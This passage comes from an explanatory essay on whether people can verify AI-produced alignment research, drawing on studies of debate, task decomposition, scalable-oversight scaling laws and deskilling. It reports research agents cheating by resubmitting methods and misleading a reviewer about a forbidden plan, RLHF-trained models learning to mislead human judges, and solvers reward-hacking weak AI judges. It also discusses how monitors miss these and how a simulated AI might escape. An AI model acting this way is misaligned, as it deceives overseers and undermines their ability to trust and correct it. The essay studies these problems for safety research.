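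Human advice about which methods to try did not seem to help, since agents that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as those that chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues had found that vague but varied starting points helped their agents a lot, so a little guidance may help keep agents from all trying the same thing. But when a problem has a good metric, people may not need to know which solutions look promising.

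AI did much of the checking for cheating. Before each method ran, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and compared it with a short paper the agent had to write describing the method. Afterwards, monitors searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from a cheating attempt.

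The true rate of cheating could be higher, because these are only the cases that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also confirmed each suspected case, so the agents and their final judge may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring or select only the runs that made it look best.

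They also tested a setup closer to the chain of agents described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by one combined measure (158 to Sonnet's 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the Petri audit with only about 2,400 training examples. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%.

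This is some evidence that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one. But the gap in ability was small, and the unfinished model had already had some alignment training. Sonnet was also trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test, unlike in the main experiment. The audit covered only the ten listed failures. If a new model had another failure that nobody had thought of, the agents would have had no score to improve and the audit might have missed it.

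### Two papers that the experts rejected

Researchers without a score to aim for have to decide what would count as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for running the AI and further money for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

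One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other concerned how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it has seen before. Only the first is close to alignment, but both required the agents to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would be convincing, and notice when an approach had failed.

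The reviewers scored the papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. They thought the agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to their own early ones. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. In the persona project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful ones existed, which one reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

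The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem without help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents reported their negative results honestly. Their helpers invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised. One warned that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show that no measure would work, and a human reviewer made much the same complaint. The agents responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of designing the better study that was needed. The agents' own reviewer never approved a draft, but since both papers were bad, this doesn't show that it could recognise good research.

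Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. They saw similar failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they had not yet tested Anthropic's strongest models, and later models may do better.

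This attempt at outsourcing failed because the agents didn't produce a good answer, and the reviewers could easily tell. The agents' failure gives no reason to think that people couldn't answer the questions themselves, and people had in fact already answered them.

The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, so they resemble the clients in Wentworth's examples who could have done the work themselves. The study therefore shows that experts can recognise a bad answer to a question they have studied closely. It gives little evidence about whether they would recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found, or a bad answer much more persuasive than these.

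### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's account of its "research intern" gives some idea of how companies divide research between people and AI outside such experiments. In August 2026, its research staff were using the equivalent of 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work. Agents wrote code, monitored training runs and solved technical problems, but very little of their output was high-level planning. These figures are self-reported and cover AI research in general, not only alignment.

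An automated system estimated how often the agents succeeded, counting only tasks with an outcome it could confirm. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't break this figure down by type of intervention, so it's unclear whether people were correcting serious mistakes or just supplying missing details.

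OpenAI says people still decide what to work on, which results to pursue, and whether to expand, pause or deploy a system. This fits the failures Kirgis and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that agents would make all of these decisions badly. OpenAI may leave some of them to people because a mistake would have serious consequences, or because it couldn't tell whether an agent had decided well.

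### Outsourcing alignment in parts

By late 2026, people could outsource some alignment research to AI. If people can state a problem in advance and measure success in several ways, agents can search for a solution, and people can test the result on data the agents have not seen. People still need to watch for cheating and read the winning method. Agents can also do the engineering for less well-defined projects while a person decides what the experiments should establish.

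People still have to decide which failures matter and whether a benchmark measures them. These decisions are harder to check because people can't tell from a benchmark's results whether it is the right benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in this sort of judgement to go unnoticed.

So even if people can't outsource all of alignment, they can outsource some of the research. DirectedEvolution's argument works better when applied to one part at a time. If people can't check an AI's choice of benchmark because nobody knows what a good benchmark would be, human researchers have the same problem. But if an agent simply chooses badly, as the agents in the NeurIPS projects did, a person may choose well.

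Delegating the measurable parts could help with the others. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers who work on well-specified problems have less time for vaguer ones that need their judgement. But a developer might mistake progress on the measurable parts for progress on the whole. Even with a hundred new ways to reduce known kinds of deception, the developer would not know how likely an unknown kind was.

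None of these projects tested the kind of checking an overall safety assessment needs. Wen and colleagues had correct labels, Chen and colleagues had benchmarks, and the reviewers of the NeurIPS projects had their own research to compare with. A developer assessing the most capable system yet would have to judge research on a question nobody had answered.

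## Does greater expertise let people check more?

The expertise reply depends on the assumption that people who understand alignment better can also judge alignment research better. In his original post, Wentworth expected even partial understanding to help. His example was the boss who trusts a language model's answer because a colleague has found no sign of deception. Wentworth argued that a boss who had thought about other ways for alignment to fail would be more likely to notice the mistake, but not likely enough that anyone should feel comfortable.

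Wentworth accepted that people sometimes know just enough to harm themselves, but he blamed overconfidence more than the knowledge. This distinction may not help much in practice. If a researcher takes a short course on alignment and then starts approving papers she would once have passed to a colleague, she may let more errors through, even though she knows more.

He meant expertise in how to align systems more capable than people, and someone could become far better at judging papers about present-day models without gaining any of it.

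### What a better reviewer is worth

A reviewer could gain a lot from study. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of an AI's proposals for aligning its successor are correct, and that she accepts 90% of the correct ones and, at first, 20% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, she accepts 45 correct ones and 190 incorrect ones, so an accepted proposal has only a 19% chance of being correct. If she learns enough to accept just 5% of the incorrect ones, the chance rises to 49%, and at 1% it rises to 83%.

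So far the AI has submitted each proposal once. Suppose a developer instead has it write ten versions of each proposal and keeps whichever version the reviewer finds most convincing. An incorrect proposal now has ten chances to get past her. If she accepts a fraction b of incorrect versions, and her mistakes on different versions are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is:

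1 − (1 − b)¹⁰

When b is 1%, this comes to about 9.6%. Nearly all the correct proposals also get through, but there are far fewer of them.

| Incorrect versions she accepts | Chance that an accepted proposal is correct, with one version | With the best of ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 6% |
| 5% | 49% | 12% |
| 1% | 83% | 36% |

Her study still helps, since 36% is much better than 6%, but selection has undone more than half of her gain. The calculation probably overstates the harm from selection when the ten drafts are versions of the same idea, because a flaw she notices in one may be just as visible in the others. It may understate the harm from training, which can adjust a model after many thousands of ratings instead of choosing among ten drafts.

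In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers. Reviewers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

Training made the models more persuasive but hardly more accurate. On the passages, reviewers accepted 41.0% of incorrect answers before the models were trained and 65.1% afterwards. With a different stand-in for approval, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase there was not due to less effort. The model had learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests and were harder to read. Models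 trained on the true answers misled people much less often.

Wen and colleagues did not compare reviewers of different ability, so they could not say whether experts would have been fooled less often. Fewer mistakes would convince experts, but training a model on their approval would still reward it for the mistakes that did.

### Experts and outsiders on the same questions

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that provides one of the clearest comparisons of experts with outsiders. Experts answered 65% of the questions in their own field correctly. Outsiders who had or were studying for doctorates in other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

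The outsiders were clever and used to research but lacked knowledge of the particular field. This fits Wentworth's view that people need the right kind of expertise. But the question writers tried to stump people who could use a search engine, so the gap between experts and outsiders is probably wider than it would be on ordinary questions. The experts also got about a third of the answers wrong.

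People without scientific training do badly too, and pooling their answers helps only a little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people recruited online on questions from a harder selection of GPQA. Individuals were right 38.3% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 44.3%. GPT-5-mini, a fairly small model, scored 68.2%.

Choosing among four answers is easier than reviewing a piece of work that may contain any number of mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments, so they accepted 56% of incorrect work and 90% of correct work. If only 5% of proposals were correct, a proposal approved by such a reviewer would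 have about an 8% chance of being correct, which is lower than for the invented beginner in the earlier example. The experts' knowledge may still have helped, because outsiders might have caught fewer errors.

Sometimes experience does not seem to help. Companies run A/B tests to compare two versions of a web page or product by showing each to different users. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience of running such tests predicted the results of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on 24 of the 50. In an earlier survey by Ron Kohavi, more than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight tests. They got an average of 2.3 right, and nobody got the six needed to win a prize.

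The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people can develop reliable intuitions when their field is regular enough to predict and they get good feedback on their judgements. People who run A/B tests get feedback from every test, but users' reactions may depend on too many small details for anyone to predict them from the design. Alignment researchers are worse off because they can't yet find out whether their judgements about systems more capable than people are right, and nobody knows how regular those systems' behaviour will be.

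Predicting the result of an A/B test is different from checking someone's work. An expert who can't guess which page will do better may still be very good at noticing that a test had too few users. Alignment reviewers need both skills, because they have to find the faults in each experiment and then predict how a new system will behave.

### Letting AI systems argue

Companies could improve their reviewers directly. Bowkis and colleagues mention selecting and training reviewers, building interfaces that highlight a project's important decisions, and using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of each other's answers and revise their own. They think such measures will probably fall short because human judgement has limits that training can't remove. They therefore look to scalable oversight, in which AI supplies some of what the reviewer lacks.

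Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. A simple version has four steps:

1. A developer gives two copies of a capable model different answers to the same question.
2. Each copy argues for its answer and replies to the other for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems right.
4. If the debate is part of training, the developer rewards the copy that won.

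Supporters of debate hope that it is harder to defend a falsehood than to expose one. Suppose one copy of an AI defends a 200-page case that a new model is safe. The judge can't check every page, but the other copy can direct her to one crucial experiment and object that the new model could see a file name revealing that it was being tested. She then has to settle only that objection, but she still needs to understand why a file name could matter and whether the rest of the case is enough to show that the model is safe.

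Early experiments imitated a lack of expertise by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges chose between two answers to questions about a text that only the debaters could read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between people, and 74% after questioning a single human adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. With AI debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is no clear difference. Accuracy also varied between judges, and each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time after human debates. But the researchers could identify that half only afterwards, so some of those judges may have been lucky.

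A judge who lacks a text only needs to be shown the right sentence, but a judge who lacks expertise may not understand that sentence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a lack of expertise. They asked people about ten scientific and technical subjects that few of them would know well, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half to begin with a false general belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

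Debate raised the accuracy of people who lacked knowledge from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little with a single AI adviser arguing for one of the two statements (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Even with debate, a developer could not rely on judges who were right 58% of the time, when random guessing would have given 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to about 65%. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy further.

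People who already know something about a subject may benefit more from a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised the accuracy of those who began with mainstream scientific views from 64.2% to 71.1%, the largest gain of any group. But when similar people had only one adviser, their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, so their initial views did not protect them from a one-sided case. A stronger adviser can make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes work by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with more capable AI advisers and became less accurate as a result.

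### Judges who can be fooled

Each side in a debate can also exploit the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems argue over who was guilty in detective stories. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its argument, adding jargon or committing a logical fallacy. Among 369 people, the tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Speaking order had a larger effect. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

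Some of the results suggest that knowing what to look for helps. Only 30% of people correctly identified which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence, rather than motive or opportunity, to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people may be quicker to notice tricks on a side they already disbelieve, and Liu and colleagues did not teach anyone to notice tricks or attend to physical evidence.

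Their debaters used the tricks because the researchers told them to. Training could teach models such tricks without anyone asking for it, as it did with the incorrect programs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate would prevent this. They trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. At first the solver improved, but later its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising, because it was learning to fool the judge. Adding a critic that attacked each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer.

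The critic also improved the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, the solver learned to fool it sooner, but another round of debate offset this. In this experiment, help from AI partly made up for the judge's weakness.

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic's objections to 150 words. Before that, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, even against correct solutions, because the judge favored length. The limit solved the problem, but Kenton and colleagues note that it may leave a critic unable to explain a subtle flaw. The researchers knew the critic was exploiting the judge's preference for length because they had the true answers. A developer using debate in a safety assessment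 wouldn't have those answers, and would have to work out whether the side that won nearly every time was right.

AI judges don't always respond as people do. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved one model's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and may have reduced another's from 85.3% to 79.0%. The kind of help can matter too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two AI advisers that work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest AI judges by 6.3% and lowered the accuracy of stronger ones by about 3%. If people are similar, beginners may do best with a method that experts should avoid. But cooperating advisers with the same blind spot can agree on the wrong answer.

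### Splitting the question

Task decomposition tries to make judgements easier by making them smaller. Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the AI did most of the organising:

1. The AI splits a question into smaller ones.
2. It answers each of these and gives its confidence in each answer.
3. A person answers the ones on which its confidence is below 80%, and can overrule it on the rest.
4. The AI combines all the answers into one.

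Xu and colleagues tried this on questions that the AI had found difficult. People's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that required searching for facts, 25 points on questions about long texts, and 18 points on a set of very hard academic questions. It did not improve on any of the three sets about detecting deception. The researchers think the AI had broken down the subject of each conversation rather than the question of whether somebody was being deceptive. For example, a person can confirm that every statement in a sales pitch is true without noticing that the seller never mentions the price.

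This failure matters for alignment because detecting deception is one of the main things a developer would want help with. It also shows that decomposition still requires someone to understand the original question well enough to notice when the smaller questions don't add up to it. The AI could suggest a better split, but people would then have to judge the suggestion.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will be fuzzy too, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next agent is scheming. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each smaller question clearly and correctly, but experts could easily disagree about this one. Splitting the task is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody yet knows how often this is true in alignment. People must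 also combine the answers, which is difficult when the answers share assumptions.

Xu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the difficult questions, participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's answer when it was right, and the explanations made no clear difference when it was wrong.

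People can still improve accuracy where an AI is unsure. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI was more accurate than people when it was confident and less accurate when it was not, so combining the two worked best. Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, and letting people answer where the AI was unsure raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. Experts would probably have answered more of the questions correctly than the participants, who were recruited online.

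### How far a weaker judge can stretch

Experiments with AI overseers give some idea of what happens as the gap between judge and judged grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play games in which one side, the guard, tries to stop the other from getting away with something. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the guard's score in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the guard's chance of winning is:

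1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Players with equal scores each win half the time, and a guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. A model's score in a particular game can differ from its score for general ability, so the researchers measured how quickly the game score rose as the general score rose.

In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were not much harder to judge. When the guards had to find a hidden fault in a program, greater capability helped their opponents more than it helped the guards. Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of overseers in which each model checks the next, much as in Leike's plan. They calculated that, when the system being overseen was 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, but only 10.0% of the time with hidden faults in programs and 9.4% in a simulated attempt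 by an AI to escape. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

These results partly support the expertise reply, because better judges do catch more in at least some kinds of task. They also suggest that how much a judge gains from greater ability depends heavily on the kind of checking. But the judges were AI models, and their scores for general ability came from a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. A human researcher who spends five years studying alignment might improve in a very different way.

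### Checking a plan for checking

Debate and decomposition are plans for checking, roughly like the one DirectedEvolution suggested in the exchange with Wentworth. Wentworth answered that the client with the red lines should draw some herself, and that answer therefore also applies to people who use debate or decomposition.

If she tried to draw it herself, she would discover that her request was impossible, a problem she could easily miss in a plan. A debate about which of two drawings better satisfies the request would assume that the request made sense. An AI could tell her that it doesn't, but the expert in the sketch told her that too.

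People can't check alignment just by looking at a drawing, and DirectedEvolution expected that companies eager to sell their new systems would not be satisfied with qualitative objections. So a check has to convince people who would rather not hear the answer. Expertise that stays in one researcher's head won't do this, but a good method of checking might, if others can see it work on problems they understand.

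People can use such problems to test a plan for checking, as the debate experiments did, and this is an advantage of DirectedEvolution's approach. But it is hard to know whether the plan will also work on alignment. Vanessa Kosoy raised a similar problem in her review of Wentworth's post. She imagined training an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible to its audience, which would seem to deal with the client's misunderstandings. But people would have to train it on subjects where they could tell whether the explanations had worked, and they could not reliably test it on alignment research because they are not experts in alignment.

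### Using experts as the answer key

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. The experts' verdicts serve as the right answers, and the non-experts are in the position that all of humanity might one day be in with a more capable AI. This follows a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it as having a non-expert use some method to supervise a capable model, then comparing the result with what an expert's supervision would have achieved.

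Suppose people must decide whether an experiment supports the claim that a model is honest. If non-experts are right 50% of the time alone and 65% of the time with debate, and experts are right 80% of the time, debate has closed half of the gap between them. To measure the value of expertise in the same way, researchers could teach one group of non-experts about alignment for a month, give a second group an AI assistant, give a third group both, and see which group came closest to the experts. None of the experiments described here made this comparison, which would help people decide whether to study alignment or build better tools for checking it.

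Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research finished after an AI's training data ends, so the AI has not seen the results. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with an agent's help. This would show which errors different kinds of review miss. Because the researchers would know where all the hidden errors were, they could repeat the test with reviewers of different experience.

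Each of these tests works only if somebody knows the answer. For GPQA, researchers could compare people's answers with those of the specialists who wrote the questions. The experts who rejected the agents' NeurIPS papers had spent months on the same problems. Expertise clearly lets people check more in cases like these. Researchers can settle some disagreements about present-day models by running the models, and they could use the results to find out whose judgement is best.

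Nobody can do the same for a claim that a system far more capable than people is aligned. If experts share a mistaken idea, a test that treats their verdicts as correct will reward people for learning the mistake. The people who study alignment may well be getting better at judging solutions to it, but feeling surer of their judgements doesn't show that they are. In the A/B study, the practitioners' most confident predictions were right 49.3% of the time.

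## Can human understanding grow fast enough?

People who study alignment may get better at checking it, but not quickly enough. Companies keep building more capable systems, and each may take more understanding to check than the last. The expertise reply therefore depends on whether people can learn as fast as the amount they need to know grows.

### Two speeds

Some invented numbers show how the two speeds interact. Suppose a single number measures how advanced a system people can check. It starts at 1.0 and grows by 20% a year. The next system that developers want to build requires a level of only 0.8 at first, but this requirement grows by 50% a year. After t years:

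- People can check systems up to 1.0 × 1.2ᵗ.
- The next system requires 0.8 × 1.5ᵗ.

People start with a lead, but after one year their understanding and the level needed to check the next system are both 1.2, and from then on they can't check the next system. After three years, their understanding has reached about 1.7 and the next system requires 2.7. Their understanding has grown the whole time, and Wentworth would be right that they could delegate more each year, but they still couldn't delegate the work they most needed.

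Now suppose people start behind, at 0.8, and developers hold the requirement at 1.0 by not building more capable AI. If people still learn at 20% a year, they catch up in about 15 months. Wentworth's reply works as he intended in this case, because people who can't check a solution today will be able to check it once they catch up.

More generally, let L be people's starting level divided by the starting requirement, a the yearly growth of their understanding, and b the yearly growth of the requirement. If L is above 1 and b is larger than a, people keep their lead for this many years:

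ln L / ln((1 + b) / (1 + a))

| Change to the first example | How long people keep their lead |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 year |
| People start at 1.6 instead of 1.0 | 3.1 years |
| Understanding grows by 40% a year instead of 20% | 3.2 years |
| The requirement grows by 25% a year instead of 50% | 5.5 years |
| The requirement grows by 20% a year instead of 50% | Indefinitely |

Halving the growth of the requirement helps more here than doubling the growth of understanding, though the table doesn't show which would be easier.

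Real understanding is unlikely to grow this smoothly. One good idea could take people from 0.8 to 2.0 in a month. They could also spend years on a wrong theory, as physicists did with the aether, and become more expert in it without getting better at judging what is true. An unnoticed problem would be worse. If it made the true requirement 30% higher than people believed, the first example would start at 1.04 instead of 0.8, and people would be behind from the first day while believing they had a year.

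A single number also leaves out differences between kinds of work. People might be well ahead in checking experiments but well behind in checking safety assessments, and a good average would not make up for that. The two speeds affect each other too, because AI can speed up human learning by teaching people, or slow it by doing the work they would have learned from.

### How fast the field is growing

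The number of people doing the research has grown at close to the invented rate. By one count of safety organisations, about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 in 2025. Growth since 2010 fits a rate of about 21% a year. The count leaves out many people who do such work elsewhere, including at Chinese institutes, and it can be wrong about the organisations it covers. It lists ten people at one academic centre, but a researcher there thought the true figure was about 18.

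Published research on AI safety has grown faster. A language model searched the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and identified 9 AI safety papers from 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers) and 999 from 2026 (8.3%), though one of the three 2026 conferences had not yet taken place.

Neither figure measures how well people understand alignment. Twice as many researchers may repeat each other's work, or all wait for the same missing idea. Expertise in Wentworth's sense also covers systems more capable than people, while much of the new research is about present-day models. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, and 34 were about scheming and deception. In the count of organisations, groups devoted to agent foundations, the theory of how very capable agents would reason and act,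 had the equivalent of only eight people in 2025. These small numbers may be misleading, since researchers publish much of this work outside conferences. A good interpretability paper could also teach people more about scheming than a poor paper on that subject.

Training programmes account for some of the growth. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, was the lead organisation on 48 of the conference papers, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, which led 42 and contributed to 107 in all. A newcomer who writes a paper with a mentor has her judgement corrected, and reviewers of alignment research badly need that kind of feedback. But a doctorate takes about five years, so a student who began one at the start of the first example would finish four years after people had fallen behind. Mentors also can't teach an understanding of superhuman systems, because they don't have one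 themselves.

Newcomers could learn faster if the field agreed on what it had learned. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that mature sciences share a paradigm, which includes model examples of good problems and solutions. Some researchers think interpretability has reached this stage, but views on the larger questions still differ widely. One critic of automated alignment guesses that when AI can take over safety research, people will have done closer to 0.1% than 95% of the work needed to align superintelligence. Carlsmith is much more optimistic. Given this disagreement, nobody can say how fast understanding is growing, or even whether it is growing steadily.

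AI's role in research is easier to measure, and Anthropic's rating of how much of its research Claude leads has risen steeply. Nobody can convert this rating into the example's units, but its rise gives little reason to expect the requirement to grow slowly.

### Learning with AI

Alignment researchers now do much of their work with AI, so they could produce more without understanding more. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects programmers who are learning something new. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a fairly obscure Python library. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience. Half of them, chosen at random from all 52, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

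The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. People need this skill to check an AI's code. The AI group wasn't clearly faster either, partly because some people spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin also watched a recording of every session and found six ways of using the assistant. In three, people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking only about concepts or by getting the AI to explain its code. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% for these three, and from 24% to 39% for the other three, in which people relied on the AI more heavily. This suggests researchers could use AI and still learn. But only about 26 people had the assistant, and they chose how to use it,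 so the ones who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which is a poor way to study.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

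These experiments were short, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted tended to improve more slowly, except for those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. One explanation is that the elite users added AI to their practice while others replaced practice with it, and that the contests' qualifying rounds selected people who had really learned. The data can't show that AI caused the difference. Still, two people can hand in equally good work done with AI and have learned very different amounts, so an AI company might want to test its reviewers without AI occasionally.

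Beginners also learn from their colleagues. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of 13 junior software developers, 12 described no longer needing to ask senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because AI told them. They still asked about a project's conventions and overall design. Most thought they learned less deeply with AI, and some had made rules for themselves, such as never using a function they didn't understand. Because senior developers get fewer simple questions, they have fewer chances to notice that a beginner has misunderstood something basic.

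### What happened to experienced doctors

Experts might lose skills they already have. Some clinics use AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations done without AI.

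The fall could have other causes. The patients before and after differed somewhat. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but Zhou thinks others probably remained. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

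| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small lasting change.

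Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in their study had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. That would be good news for a hospital whose AI breaks down, but alignment researchers are unlikely to stop using AI, so they are more like the Polish doctors.

There is little medical evidence that AI either erodes or builds doctors' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors.

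*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is harming learning on a large scale, and that existing measures could easily miss such an effect. Companies can see how much people produce with AI, but they seldom find out what people could do without it. An AI developer might see its alignment team write twice as many papers without knowing whether the team had become any better at judging them.

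### Learning from programs that play better

Evidence from board games is more hopeful. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, players made better decisions and more often chose moves nobody had played before. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters examples of them. All four then did better on new positions that used the same ideas, although four people are too few to support firm conclusions.

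These Go players learned from programs far stronger than themselves, so people can come to understand more than they could have discovered alone. But a player who picks up a bad idea loses games and can drop it. A researcher who learned a bad theory of scheming from a persuasive AI might see no sign of the error until somebody relied on the theory. AI could most safely teach people the parts of alignment where experiments can reveal their misunderstandings.

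### Who will train the checkers?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a race much like the one between the two curves. As computing power and knowledge accumulate, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, but the cost of checking the result can't fall as fast because checking takes human time and experience. They conclude that human checking will become the scarce resource in the economy.

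Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be able to check AI's work. Junior employees become experts partly by doing routine work, so a company that automates this work stops training the people who would later check the AI. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Experts also turn what they know into training data for their replacements, which the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". As AI gets ahead of human oversight, companies find it profitable to deploy systems that nobody has checked.

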